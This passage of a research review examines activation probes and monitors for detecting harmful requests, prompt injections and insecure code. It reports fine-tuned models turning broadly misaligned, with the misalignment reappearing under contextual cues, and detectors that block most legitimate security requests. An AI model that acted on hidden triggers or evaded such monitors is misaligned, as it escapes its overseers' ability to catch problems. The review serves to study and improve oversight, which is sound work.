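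Wang and colleagues show that their result doesn't depend much on the probe or the layer. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all failed on AdvBench, and so did probes on base models. Logistic regression and a small neural network also flagged most of the harmless rewrites. But every probe was trained on harmful requests from one dataset and harmless requests from another, so the training data could still be the cause.

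Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether each request was harmful. The models were 96.5–99.8% accurate on AdvBench and HarmBench and at least 99.8% accurate on Alpaca and Dolly. So the models can recognise the harmful requests that the probes missed, and the researchers blame current probing methods rather than the models' understanding. But the models may recognise harm only when asked, in which case the information wasn't available to the probes. The direct test also didn't include the harmless rewrites or XSTest, where the probes gave their false alarms.

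Wang and colleagues plotted the activations along the two directions in which they vary most, and found that harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites overlapped. This is weak evidence against a harmfulness direction. In the example above, phrasing causes most of the variation, so the same kind of plot would hide the smaller effect of harm.

The Olmo 3 analysis used the same rewrites and offers some support for the second explanation. It measured how well directions trained on other data ranked the harmful originals above the harmless rewrites. AUROC was roughly 0.5–0.7 with random weights and tended to rise during training. Changing "bomb" to "bread" therefore seems to lower the score computed from the trained model's activations, though perhaps not enough to bring it below a threshold set on other data.

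An experiment that changed only the training data gives more direct support, although it concerns prompt injections rather than harmful requests. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that text lengths and position in the conversation were enough for an AUROC of 0.91–0.98 on the usual test. They then added harmless examples to the training data, both the same conversations without the injection and harmless text formatted like an injection. This had a large effect on false alarms across six models.

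| Harmless test material | Flagged, usual training data | Flagged, with added examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations without an injection | 41–80% | 4–27% |
| Text formatted like an injection | 92–98% | 3–16% |

With a threshold set on normal traffic, the new probe still detected a median of 95% of the attacks that had succeeded against the agent. False alarms remained low in new applications, but the share of attacks detected depended on the model and the threshold. So the activations must have allowed a better readout than the first probes provided. The added examples also improved a text-only filter, so some of the gain may come from better use of wording rather than from the model's representation of the attacker's purpose.

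For harmful requests, the corresponding training data would be harmful and harmless requests with the same subject and phrasing but different purposes. If probes trained on these requests still failed on new subjects, the better explanation would be that the model doesn't represent harmfulness, or represents it inconsistently.

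## Requests on the same subject with different purposes

Pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same subject are a harder test of a harmfulness direction, because a direction that only tracks the topic can't separate them. Schwarz built 450 such pairs. A pair might consist of a request for help adapting a malicious program for an attack and a request for help analysing the same program during an authorised incident response. Schwarz doesn't publish the requests because some contain dangerous instructions.

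### Thresholds that block legitimate work

Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair by hand. A request counts as harmful if fulfilling it would materially help someone do harm. Dangerous vocabulary alone doesn't make a request harmful, so a request to classify or translate harmful material can be legitimate. The main test set has 70 pairs, seven in each of ten categories. Three other sets have 120, 217 and 43 pairs.

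The directions came from broad data that contained none of these pairs. Schwarz adapted Llorente-Saguer's method, again taking the maximum over all tokens, and calculated the mean difference between 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca requests. Schwarz used another 100 requests from each dataset to choose the layer and to set a threshold that about 95% of the harmful requests exceeded, then applied each model's direction and threshold, unchanged, to the matched pairs. In the table, the AUROC on broad data measures how well each direction separates 320 further AdvBench requests from the 250 harmless questions in XSTest.

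| Model | AUROC, broad data | AUROC, main set | Pair ranking | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 0.829 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 0.886 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 0.929 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 0.929 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 0.929 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

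The detectors caught almost every harmful request but blocked 69–99% of the legitimate ones. At the same thresholds, they blocked at most 3 of the 250 XSTest questions, although those questions contain alarming words. A low false-block rate on XSTest is therefore weak evidence that a detector will rarely block legitimate requests from people who work on dangerous subjects.

Pair ranking stayed high because comparing the two requests in a pair cancels whatever they share. Both measures come from the same readout here, so the earlier formula applies. It estimates that what the two requests share accounts for a little over twice as much variance as noise in Llama, and slightly less variance than noise in Qwen 2.5 32B. The shared part seems to be more specific than the broad category, because Llama's pair ranking fell from 0.829 to 0.712, close to its AUROC, when Schwarz matched each harmful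 request with a legitimate request from another pair in the same category.

A badly placed threshold explains only part of the false blocking. Schwarz kept each direction fixed, chose a new threshold using some of the matched pairs, and tested it on the others. The average of the miss rate and the false-block rate was still 23–33%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the three other sets of pairs, the original thresholds gave similar results, catching 84–100% of harmful requests and blocking 47–100% of legitimate ones.

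Schwarz calls this pattern the Entanglement Wall and set numerical criteria for it in advance. A readout must do well on broad data, lose more than 0.10 in AUROC on the matched pairs, still rank pairs better than chance, and have an average error above 20% with a new threshold. At the original threshold, it must also miss too many harmful requests or block too many harmless ones. The 95% confidence intervals must support each condition. Llama and the two Mistral models met all the criteria. The verdict for the two Qwen models was mixed because the confidence intervals for their error with a new threshold went as low as 17%. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the interval for the AUROC loss also went as low as 0.086.

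The mixed verdict means that the severity of the problem varies between models, but even the Qwen detectors blocked most of the legitimate requests. The reason for the variation is unclear, because the five models differ in size, family and training, and the Llama and smaller Qwen versions had been modified to refuse less. A compressed version of Qwen 2.5 32B wrote the requests in the main set, which might also have affected that model's results.

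### Why other classifiers miss harmful requests

Schwarz trained three other classifiers on the same broad data and activations: logistic regression, a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries, and a small neural network. Schwarz set their thresholds by the same rule, but these classifiers made the opposite mistake. These are the counts for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Classifier | AdvBench caught (of 320) | XSTest blocked (of 250) | Harmful requests in pairs caught (of 70) | Legitimate requests in pairs blocked (of 70) |
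|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 311 | 0 | 70 | 69 |
| Logistic regression | 304 | 0 | 37 | 5 |
| Curved support vector machine | 309 | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| Small neural network | 310 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

The results on AdvBench and XSTest are almost the same in every row, so they don't reveal the difference. In the broad data, all four classifiers leave a wide gap between the scores of harmful and harmless requests, and any threshold in that gap separates them equally well. The scores of the matched requests seem to fall inside the gap.

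Suppose AdvBench requests score 10 on average and ordinary harmless requests score 0, while the harmful and legitimate requests in the pairs average 8 and 6. If the AdvBench scores are normally distributed, a threshold that catches 95% of them lies 1.64 standard deviations below 10. With a standard deviation of 3, the threshold is about 5.1, and the detector flags most requests in the pairs, including the legitimate ones. If the standard deviation is 1, the threshold is about 8.4, and the detector passes most of them, including the harmful ones. A threshold of 7 would work better, but the broad data give no reason to choose it.

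The classifiers may fail in opposite ways because they treat variation within a class differently. The mean difference ignores how much activations vary within a class, so its scores can spread widely. The other classifiers are fitted to separate the classes and tend to compress that variation, which would keep the threshold close to the typical AdvBench score. Length may also contribute, because the requests in the main set have 20–38 words each, and taking the maximum over many tokens could raise the mean-difference scores of both requests in a pair.

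Across the five models, the three other classifiers caught 20–67% of the harmful requests and blocked 0–21% of the legitimate ones. Logistic regression also ranked the requests better than the mean difference did, with an AUROC of 0.799–0.893. Some of its errors came from the threshold. In Qwen 2.5 32B, it missed 40 harmful requests and blocked 2 legitimate ones, an average error of 30%. Choosing the threshold on matched pairs reduced the error to 16%.

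### Directions from better training data

Other results in the same study show that the activations allow a much better readout. Schwarz trained classifiers on the pairs themselves, using the three smaller models' activations at the last token of the user's request. Both members of a pair were kept together in either the training or the test data. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.980–0.995 on the main set, and logistic regression did as well as the more flexible classifiers, with an average error of 4–9%. When Schwarz applied the classifiers unchanged to the sets of 120 and 217 pairs, AUROC was still 0.930–0.982.

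A fixed linear readout can therefore distinguish most of these requests. This supports the view that AdvBench and Alpaca are poor training data, rather than that the models fail to represent the distinction. But Schwarz put pairs from every category into both the training and the test data, and the other sets contain different requests but not necessarily different subjects. It is therefore unclear how well such a probe would work on a kind of harm absent from its training data.

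A direction can also do well without any training on the pairs. Schwarz collected 4,082 other requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, and used 3,008 of them to calculate a whitened mean difference. In its basic form, this is

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}),$$

where the two $\mu$ are class averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how activations vary within the classes. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions along which requests vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. In the earlier example with text length, it would turn the mean difference (1, 0) towards (1, −1), the direction that cancels length.

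The whitened direction ranked every pair in the main set correctly in all three models, with an AUROC of 0.945–0.974. Schwarz then set a threshold on 1,074 requests not used to fit the direction and applied it unchanged to the pairs.

| Test data | Harmful requests caught | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Requests used to set the threshold | 95% | 0.2% |
| Main set, 70 pairs | 94–97% | 16–26% |
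| 120 pairs | 83–88% | 6–13% |
| 217 pairs | 81–85% | 5–7% |
| 43 pairs | 81–91% | 9–14% |

This is the study's best evidence for a useful fixed direction. In the same three models, the directions from AdvBench and Alpaca blocked 81–99% of the legitimate requests in the main set. The false-block rate on the pairs was still at least 24 times the rate on the requests used to set the threshold, so the threshold transferred much less well than the ranking.

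The results may also be somewhat optimistic, because Schwarz chose to test this method's threshold after seeing how well it ranked the pairs. They don't show that whitening caused the improvement, because the new directions also used more varied data, averaged the activations over tokens instead of taking the maximum, and included the model's usual chat formatting. One could find out which change mattered by calculating a plain mean difference from the larger collection with everything else unchanged.

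### What the wording reveals

Two text-only classifiers that Schwarz trained on AdvBench and Alpaca complicate this result. One used words and word pairs, and the other used short sequences of characters. Their AUROC was 0.976 and 0.987 on broad data but fell to 0.535 and 0.567 on the main set. The activation directions did better on the paired requests, so they captured something beyond the vocabulary these classifiers used.

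After training on the matched pairs, however, the two text classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.955 and 0.954. These are lower than the activation probes' AUROCs, but high enough to show that most of the labels can be predicted from the wording. In a separate test, adding the activation scores to text-based predictors did not measurably improve prediction in any of the three models.

Some of this is expected, because the label depends on what the request asks for, and words such as "analyse" or "deploy" help to express that. A classifier that relies on them isn't necessarily using a flaw in the dataset. But the language models that drafted the requests may also have used certain phrases more often in legitimate ones, and a probe could learn those phrases instead. It would then fail on requests from real users, or on an attacker who copied the legitimate phrasing.

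The phrasing does seem to differ within many pairs. Schwarz asked an AI judge to compare the two requests in every pair, in both orders. The judge said they had the same subject in 93% of the comparisons, but were asked in the same way in only 72%. When it saw the requests one at a time, it agreed more closely with the harm labels, matching 94% of them. Leaving out the pairs with conflicting labels changed the AUROC of the broad-data readouts by at most 0.023.

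The AI judge is a limited check because it used the same written criteria as Schwarz, the study's only author. No other person labelled the pairs independently. A second reviewer might disagree about which requests are legitimate, and security professionals might write different requests than a language model does.

### The pairs vary the request, not the user's intent

In the notation $H = h(T, I, C)$, the requests in each pair differ in their text $T$, which says what the user wants done. No pair keeps the same text while changing the user's hidden intent $I$ or the real context $C$.

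The review also removed many of the cases where context would matter most. Under Schwarz's criteria, a request is uncertain if the reviewer can't determine the action, target, authorisation or likely effect from the text, and only pairs with a clear contrast entered the test sets. The question of how a malicious program avoids antivirus software would be a natural candidate for exclusion, since an attacker and an incident responder could both ask it. Even if it were included, no readout could tell those two users apart.

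The AUROC of 0.980–0.995 therefore measures how well a probe distinguishes openly harmful requests from legitimate requests on the same subject. This is useful for a detector and harder than separating AdvBench from Alpaca. But a request for a legitimate-sounding analysis would count as harmless in this experiment even if an attacker then misused the analysis.

### Identical insecure code with different stated purposes

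Another way to study purpose is to keep the harmful material the same and change only the reason given for it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that did this with insecure code. The experiment was about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

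The earlier researchers fine-tuned models, meaning that they trained finished models further, on three datasets of coding tasks.

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | ordinary help with code | insecure code, without a warning | yes |
| Educational | insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course | the same insecure code | no |
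| Secure | ordinary help with code | secure code | no |

Models trained on the insecure dataset sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to code. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) reports that the original misalignment rate was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The educational dataset is an important control because the assistant's code is the same as in the insecure dataset, so the code alone can't account for the broad misalignment. The original researchers suggested that the educational examples don't imply malicious intent, because the user has asked for the flaws.

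The two datasets differ more in the assistant's apparent intent than in the user's. Users in the insecure dataset want working code for harmless purposes, but the assistant gives them insecure code without telling them. Users in the educational dataset ask for insecure code and get it. Comparing the datasets therefore does little to show whether a model can tell a malicious user from a security teacher. Testing this would require a third version of the requests, in which the user openly wants the same insecure code for an attack.

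### Misalignment that returns in familiar contexts

Models fine-tuned on the educational control data can still give misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on this dataset. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when they added a sentence about preparing class materials before each question and a note after it that included "This is for legitimate purposes only", 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. With the same additions, the rate stayed near zero for GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code. For GPT-4o trained on the educational data, it was only 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model.

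The fine-tuned model behaved worse when the prompt stated a legitimate purpose. A simple explanation is that the model learned to behave differently when a prompt resembled its training data, and that the educational wording became one of the cues. If it had instead learned that insecure code is acceptable for teaching but bad otherwise, mentioning class materials should not have changed its answers to questions on topics such as gender roles.

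Other experiments in the paper support this explanation using cues unrelated to purpose. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the models gave few misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when the system prompt included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31% of the time, even with only 20% insecure code in the fine-tuning data.

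The subject of a request can also be the cue. In another dataset, recipes for fish dishes contained poisonous ingredients, while all the other recipes were safe. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages from a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and to none of the messages from a user who was bored on a road trip. A probe can similarly pick up an incidental cue from its training data.

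In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why the stated purpose matters during training. Before fine-tuning models on insecure code, they added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example. When tested without that prompt, the models still wrote insecure code but showed much less broad misalignment than models trained on the unchanged data. The prompt's meaning mattered, because a similar-looking prompt that didn't mention the bad behaviour didn't reduce the misalignment.

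Tan and colleagues propose that the added prompt makes the bad answers less surprising to the model, so training on them changes its general behavior less. They suggest that the educational requests work the same way, since a model that has been asked for insecure code can produce it without becoming malicious.

The same method works on properties unrelated to intent. In one experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said that the model always speaks Spanish, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The effect of the educational dataset therefore requires only that the request makes the answer easier to predict, which a request for insecure code clearly does, rather than a special representation of purpose.

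### An intent contrast in the first training step

Nadaf looked for an effect of intent inside a model before any fine-tuning. Nadaf measured the gradient, which gives the change to the model's weights that most quickly improves its predictions on the training data, and did not use a probe on the activations.

For Qwen2.5-14B, Nadaf took 195 prompts unrelated to the training data, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer. The margin for a prompt is

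$$M = \log p(\text{misaligned answer}) - \log p(\text{aligned answer}),$$

so it rises when the model moves towards the misaligned answer. If $L$ is the model's error on a fine-tuning dataset, the first training step changes the weights in the direction $u = -\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L)$. The effect of a small step on the margin is then proportional to

$$R = \nabla M \cdot u.$$

Nadaf calculated $R$ for the insecure dataset and for its educational counterpart. $R$ was higher for the insecure dataset in 69% of 75 groups of related prompts. The answers in the two datasets contain the same code, so the difference must come from the requests. The difference was statistically clear but small, at about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared.

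A first training step on ordinary, harmless chat moved the model towards misaligned answers more than a step on insecure code did, so the shared effect doesn't measure harm. Only the comparison between the two versions of the same code can show an effect of purpose, and the difference between them didn't carry over to behaviour. After 375 training steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the educational version.

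The result does show that the untouched model processes the two datasets differently, because the gradient depends on the model's activations as well as on the text. But the requests differ in more than intent. One is for working code and the other is for vulnerable code, so the same answer is unexpected after the first request but expected after the second. Taking the sign of the gradient removes differences in its size, but not every effect of that mismatch. A gradient is also a direction in the space of the model's weights, so a difference between gradients doesn't identify a direction in activation space that a detector could read.

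### Identical text from reckless and careful speakers

A separate experiment by Nadaf did measure activations on identical text. The model first generated an answer under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then ran the model on that answer twice, once after a prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the writer as careful. Nadaf averaged the activations over the answer's tokens in each run and subtracted one average from the other. Because the tokens were identical, the difference reflects only the preceding description.

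Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four subjects: medicine, finance, sport and code. For each subject, the four directions that best captured the differences formed a subspace. Subspaces from different subjects had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. So the description of the writer changes the activations in a partly consistent way across subjects, which is one requirement for a fixed direction.

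However, the same procedure gave an even higher overlap of 0.80 with descriptions of writing style, such as formal and casual, so a consistent change across subjects is evidently not unique to recklessness or harm. The shared structure for reckless and careful writers is still mostly distinct from the one for style, since about 82% of it lay outside the style structure.

The subspace also affects behaviour. In one set of experiments, fine-tuning without any intervention led to misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout training, the rate fell to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Removing the original subspace also eliminated the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach, so it may have removed a more general ability to act as a bad adviser. Adding the subspace's leading direction to the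 original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

These interventions are evidence that the model can use such a direction to adopt a reckless character, but they don't show that the direction detects what a user intends. The prompts named the writer's character, so the activations might just carry words such as "reckless" or "careful" forward to the answer. Nadaf didn't test whether a score along the direction could classify new texts by their purpose. All the results come from one model and one author.

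The insecure-code experiments show an effect of training more clearly than they show a direction for intent. A stated purpose changes what a model learns from the same code, but this can happen simply because the request makes the code less surprising. The contrast between speakers shows that identical text can produce different activations depending on who seems to have written it, which makes a direction for intent more plausible.

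The insecure and educational datasets could support a more direct test. Researchers could train a probe on the last token of the code in a model that hasn't been fine-tuned, then test it on new code and new purposes. They would need to add requests that openly seek the same code for an attack, so that the legitimate and malicious requests both ask for the flaws and differ only in purpose. Both kinds of request should also share words such as "course" and "students", since a probe could otherwise succeed by detecting the classroom setting.

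## Readouts that adapt to the context

A fixed direction can track a context-dependent property if the context appears in the input before the token that the detector reads, and the model combines the context with the content and represents the result the same way each time. When one of these conditions fails, researchers can change the input, use several directions, or replace the weighted sum with a more flexible readout.

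### Asking the model before reading its activations

A prompted probe reads a model's activations after an added instruction has told the model what to judge. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested such probes on a version of GPT-4o. To detect violence, for example, they followed each passage with a yes-or-no question about whether it contained violence. A logistic probe then read the activations at the last token before the answer.

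This helps with the second condition, because the last token can draw on the whole passage and the question. It may also help with the third, because the model has to combine the relevant information to answer.

Tillman and Mossing tested probes for detecting harassment, violence, incorrect answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. Prompted probes did better than ordinary last-token probes, especially with few training examples. For harassment and violence, they also tested transfer from English to other languages and between single messages and longer conversations. In all four comparisons, prompted probes transferred at least as well as ordinary probes that did equally well on data like their training data.

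Asking the question both before and after the passage worked only slightly better than asking it just afterward. A model can therefore do most of the useful computation at the end, even if it processed the passage without the question.

### Which part of the instruction matters

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, compared instructions with different content, using nine datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. They tested each probe, a linear classifier, on a dataset not used to train it, and measured how well it ranked that dataset's malicious inputs above a shared pool of harmless ones. The table shows how much each added text changed the average AUROC, in hundredths.

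| Text added after the request | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Make a decision, with no fixed answer format | +2.14 | −0.25 | +0.41 |
| Classify the grammar | +2.00 | +0.85 | +2.33 |
| Classify the length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
| Classify as A or B, with no explanation of either | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
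| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

The meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so most of the improvement in ranking can't come from telling the model what to look for. Qwen had less room to improve because its average AUROC was already about 0.94.

The meaning of the labels mattered more at a strict threshold. This table gives the average share of malicious inputs that the probes caught when they flagged 1% of harmless ones.

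| Model | Nothing added | A or B | Malicious or benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30% | 34% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 18% | 35% | 42% |

In Llama and Gemma, naming the real classes caught more malicious inputs on all nine datasets than calling them A and B. David and Fomin caution that the size of the gain is uncertain because results at the strict threshold they used are noisy.

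Added text can also make the fourth condition hold. Without added text, Gemma's mean-difference directions for different sources of attacks were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.18. Adding a classification instruction raised the average cosine to 0.90. A direction computed from all sources but one separated the remaining source's attacks from harmless inputs with an AUROC of 0.74 without added text and about 0.93 with it.

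However, any added text raised this AUROC to about 0.93, so the increase didn't require the model to classify anything. This is possibly because the probe then always reads the same final token, whereas requests end in different ways. In Llama and Qwen, the AUROC was already 0.93 and 0.96 without added text.

### Stating a threat model in the instruction

An instruction could also state the threat model. For the program that keeps detailed logs, a detector could give the model the code, followed by "An attacker can read the logs. Is this program insecure?" In a second run, the instruction could instead describe the employee who might tamper with records.

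In the notation of Park and colleagues, the log-odds that the model answers "Yes" rather than "No" are

$$\lambda \cdot (\gamma(\text{Yes}) - \gamma(\text{No})),$$

where $\lambda$ is the model's final vector for everything it has read. The difference in brackets is a fixed direction. If the model favours the correct answer in both runs, the score is positive for the attacker and negative for the employee. The same holds with the signs reversed for a program without logs. One direction with a threshold of zero then classifies all four cases correctly, although no weighted sum of the two original facts can. The model has combined the facts and stored the result in $\lambda$.

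If a model can answer a question correctly with one word, a suitable fixed direction exists at its last step. A trained probe might find a similar or better direction in an earlier layer.

This approach can also satisfy the first condition, provided that whoever runs the detector knows how the program will be deployed. Checking several threats takes fairly little compute because, as Tillman and Mossing point out for categories of harmful content, the model can process the passage once and reuse that work for each question that follows.

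Neither study tested whether stating a threat model helps. Lbath and Amini put one before each function, but it was essentially the same for both functions in a pair. The success of the labels A and B isn't strong evidence that stating a threat model would be useless, because each input in David and Fomin's data has the same label whatever the instruction says. If the label changed with the threat model, an instruction that didn't state the threat model would omit the context that decides the label.

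David and Fomin found preliminary evidence that instructions tailored to particular benchmarks work poorly on other kinds of input, so they recommend broad criteria. A probe trained with one description of an attacker in the context might similarly fail with a different description.

### A shared direction with local corrections

Another approach leaves the input alone and lets the direction vary. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, divide the training data into environments, such as plain requests and requests disguised as role-play. Their method, CARE, learns a shared direction $w_0$ and, for each environment $z$, a correction $w_z$ at right angles to it. Both vectors have length one, and the score is

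$$w_0 \cdot h + w_z \cdot h + b,$$

where $b$ is a constant. If the environment is unknown, the detector uses only the shared direction and its own constant. An optional penalty during training encourages the shared direction to work equally well in every environment.

The corrections address the fourth condition, since the model may write the same property differently in different environments. If the operator tells the detector which environment applies, they can also make up for context that is missing from the input. For example, the MD5 line on its own has the same activation $h$ wherever it comes from. With one correction for password storage and another for checking files, its scores differ by

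$$(w_{\text{password}} - w_{\text{file}}) \cdot h.$$

The detector can therefore flag the line in one program and pass it in the other. The limit for identical inputs doesn't apply here, because the detector receives the environment as well as the text. The corrections work like the weights $w(c)$ in the earlier example with several threats.

The two vectors in the score have equal length, so the full direction in each environment is always 45 degrees from the shared one. The shared part therefore has a large influence even in an environment where it is misleading.

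To test CARE on harmful requests, Karlekar and colleagues built a strong shortcut into the training data by making 95% of harmless requests plain and 95% of harmful ones disguised. The test data had the same pattern, no pattern, or the reverse. The table shows accuracy for two of the three combinations of model and layer.

| Model and test data | Mean difference | Logistic probe | CARE, shared direction only | CARE, with corrections |
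|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, same pattern | 94.7% | 94.5% | 91.0% | 96.7% |
| Gemma 2B, no pattern | 69.3% | 70.8% | 86.8% | 70.4% |
| Gemma 2B, reversed | 44.0% | 46.5% | 81.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, same pattern | 94.0% | 94.1% | 93.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reversed | 22.7% | 37.2% | 51.5% | 47.3% |

In Gemma, the shared direction relied much less on the shortcut than the other probes did. In Qwen, it was also the most accurate probe when the pattern was reversed, but it did only about as well as guessing.

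The corrections made detection worse on the reversed data, probably because almost all plain requests in the training data were harmless. The correction for plain requests could then learn to lower every score, which causes errors when most plain requests are harmful. CARE would need enough harmful and harmless examples in each environment to learn useful corrections.

Karlekar and colleagues also applied the Gemma directions to 400 requests from a new dataset, WildGuard. The shared direction was 79.7% accurate, compared with 66.5% for the best other method and 64.7% for CARE with corrections. The corrections helped more often for steering.

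These experiments vary the style of a request, but disguising a harmful request doesn't make it harmless. They show that a better direction can avoid a shortcut, but not that CARE works when the label changes with the threat model. One could test this by treating each threat model as an environment.

Karlekar and colleagues describe how to check such an experiment by swapping the corrections between environments. In artificial data, swapping barely changed accuracy when only a shared direction carried the label, but reduced it a lot when the environments required conflicting directions. A large drop in accuracy for insecure code would be evidence that representing security requires different directions under different threats.

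CARE has no correction for a threat absent from training, so it can use only the shared direction. In a test on toxic statements about groups absent from training, the shared direction was the most accurate method in 11 of 15 comparisons. But in the logging example, the threat reverses the effect of logging, so a direction shared between threats would not be enough.

### Multiplying parts of an activation

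The third condition fails if the activations contain a weakness and a threat separately but not their product. The readout can then do the multiplication. Oldfield and colleagues use a polynomial for this, which they call a truncated polynomial classifier because a detector can stop after any term. Up to the second degree, its score is

$$s = w_0 + w \cdot h + \sum_{i,j} W_{ij} h_i h_j.$$

Here $w_0$ is a constant, and the first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. The quadratic term gives a weight $W_{ij}$ to every product of two activation coordinates.

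Suppose that the weakness is $a = p \cdot h$ and the threat is $c = q \cdot h$, for two fixed directions $p$ and $q$. Their product is

$$ac = \sum_{i,j} p_i q_j h_i h_j,$$

so setting $W_{ij} = p_i q_j$ computes it exactly. The logging example needs the score $2ac - a - c$, which comes from $W_{ij} = 2p_i q_j$ and $w = -(p + q)$.

If an activation has 4,000 coordinates, $W$ has 16 million entries. Oldfield and colleagues reduce this number by writing the quadratic term as a weighted sum of squared projections:

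$$\sum_r \lambda_r (u_r \cdot h)^2.$$

In the logging example, one squared projection is enough. Since $a$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1, they equal their own squares, and

$$2ac - a - c = -(a - c)^2.$$

The readout therefore only has to project the activation onto $p - q$ and square the result. In general, the product of a weakness and a threat takes two squares, because

$$ac = \tfrac{1}{4}(a + c)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(a - c)^2.$$

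The earlier table of three weaknesses and three threats needs six, and Oldfield and colleagues use 64, so the classifier's size wouldn't be an obstacle in cases this small.

They also average the activations over all tokens. The polynomial can therefore combine a weakness in one part of the input with a threat described in another, even if no single token's activation contains both. But if the program is long, a short description of the threat adds little to the average.

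On harmful prompts, the improvement over linear probes was small. With terms up to the fifth degree, F1 on the test set rose by 0.04 to 1.35 percentage points in four models, from the linear probes' 83–88%. The gain was larger for some categories of harm. Melo and colleagues likewise found that a small neural network detected vulnerable functions no better than a linear probe.

Neither result shows whether multiplication helps with context, because neither dataset varies the threat while keeping the text fixed. The proposed experiment, which pairs the same code with different threat models, would be a better test. If a linear probe failed on the logging examples and a quadratic one succeeded on new weaknesses and threats, the activations would contain both facts but not their combination in a form a linear probe can read.

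Oldfield and colleagues train the linear terms first, then keep them fixed while they train the higher ones. To save computation, a detector can evaluate the higher terms only when the linear score is uncertain. But a linear probe trained under one threat model may be confidently wrong under another, and the detector would then stop without evaluating the higher terms that could correct the mistake.

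### Describing activations in words

A readout can also produce text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes a method that trains two copies of a language model. The first receives a single activation in place of a token's usual starting vector and writes a description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

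This method doesn't require the fourth condition, because the first copy can learn to interpret activations that encode the same property in different ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the method might also find information that a linear probe would miss.

The descriptions can show what context a model has inferred. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, which suggested that the model had inferred that the user was a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. In a security review, a description might show that the model is treating a debug endpoint as if it were on a developer's laptop, which a single score would not show.

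But the descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that don't appear in the input. Claims about general themes are more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recur across several tokens are more likely to be true. False details are a serious weakness for judging security, because the label can depend on a detail such as whether strangers can connect to a server. A description may correctly identify the server software and still get that detail wrong.

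It is also impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, because each description takes about 500 tokens. A detector needs a further step to turn the descriptions into a decision.

Anthropic nevertheless uses tools that translate activations into text as the basis for monitors in production. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey judged that they were not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Lindsey also wrote that monitors that read activations are becoming more urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes problems harder to catch from their text alone.

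### Whose judgement the readout measures

One could object that a prompted probe no longer measures a direction for insecurity. Because the prompt includes the context and an instruction to judge the code, the probe may just be a small classifier on top of the model's own judgement.

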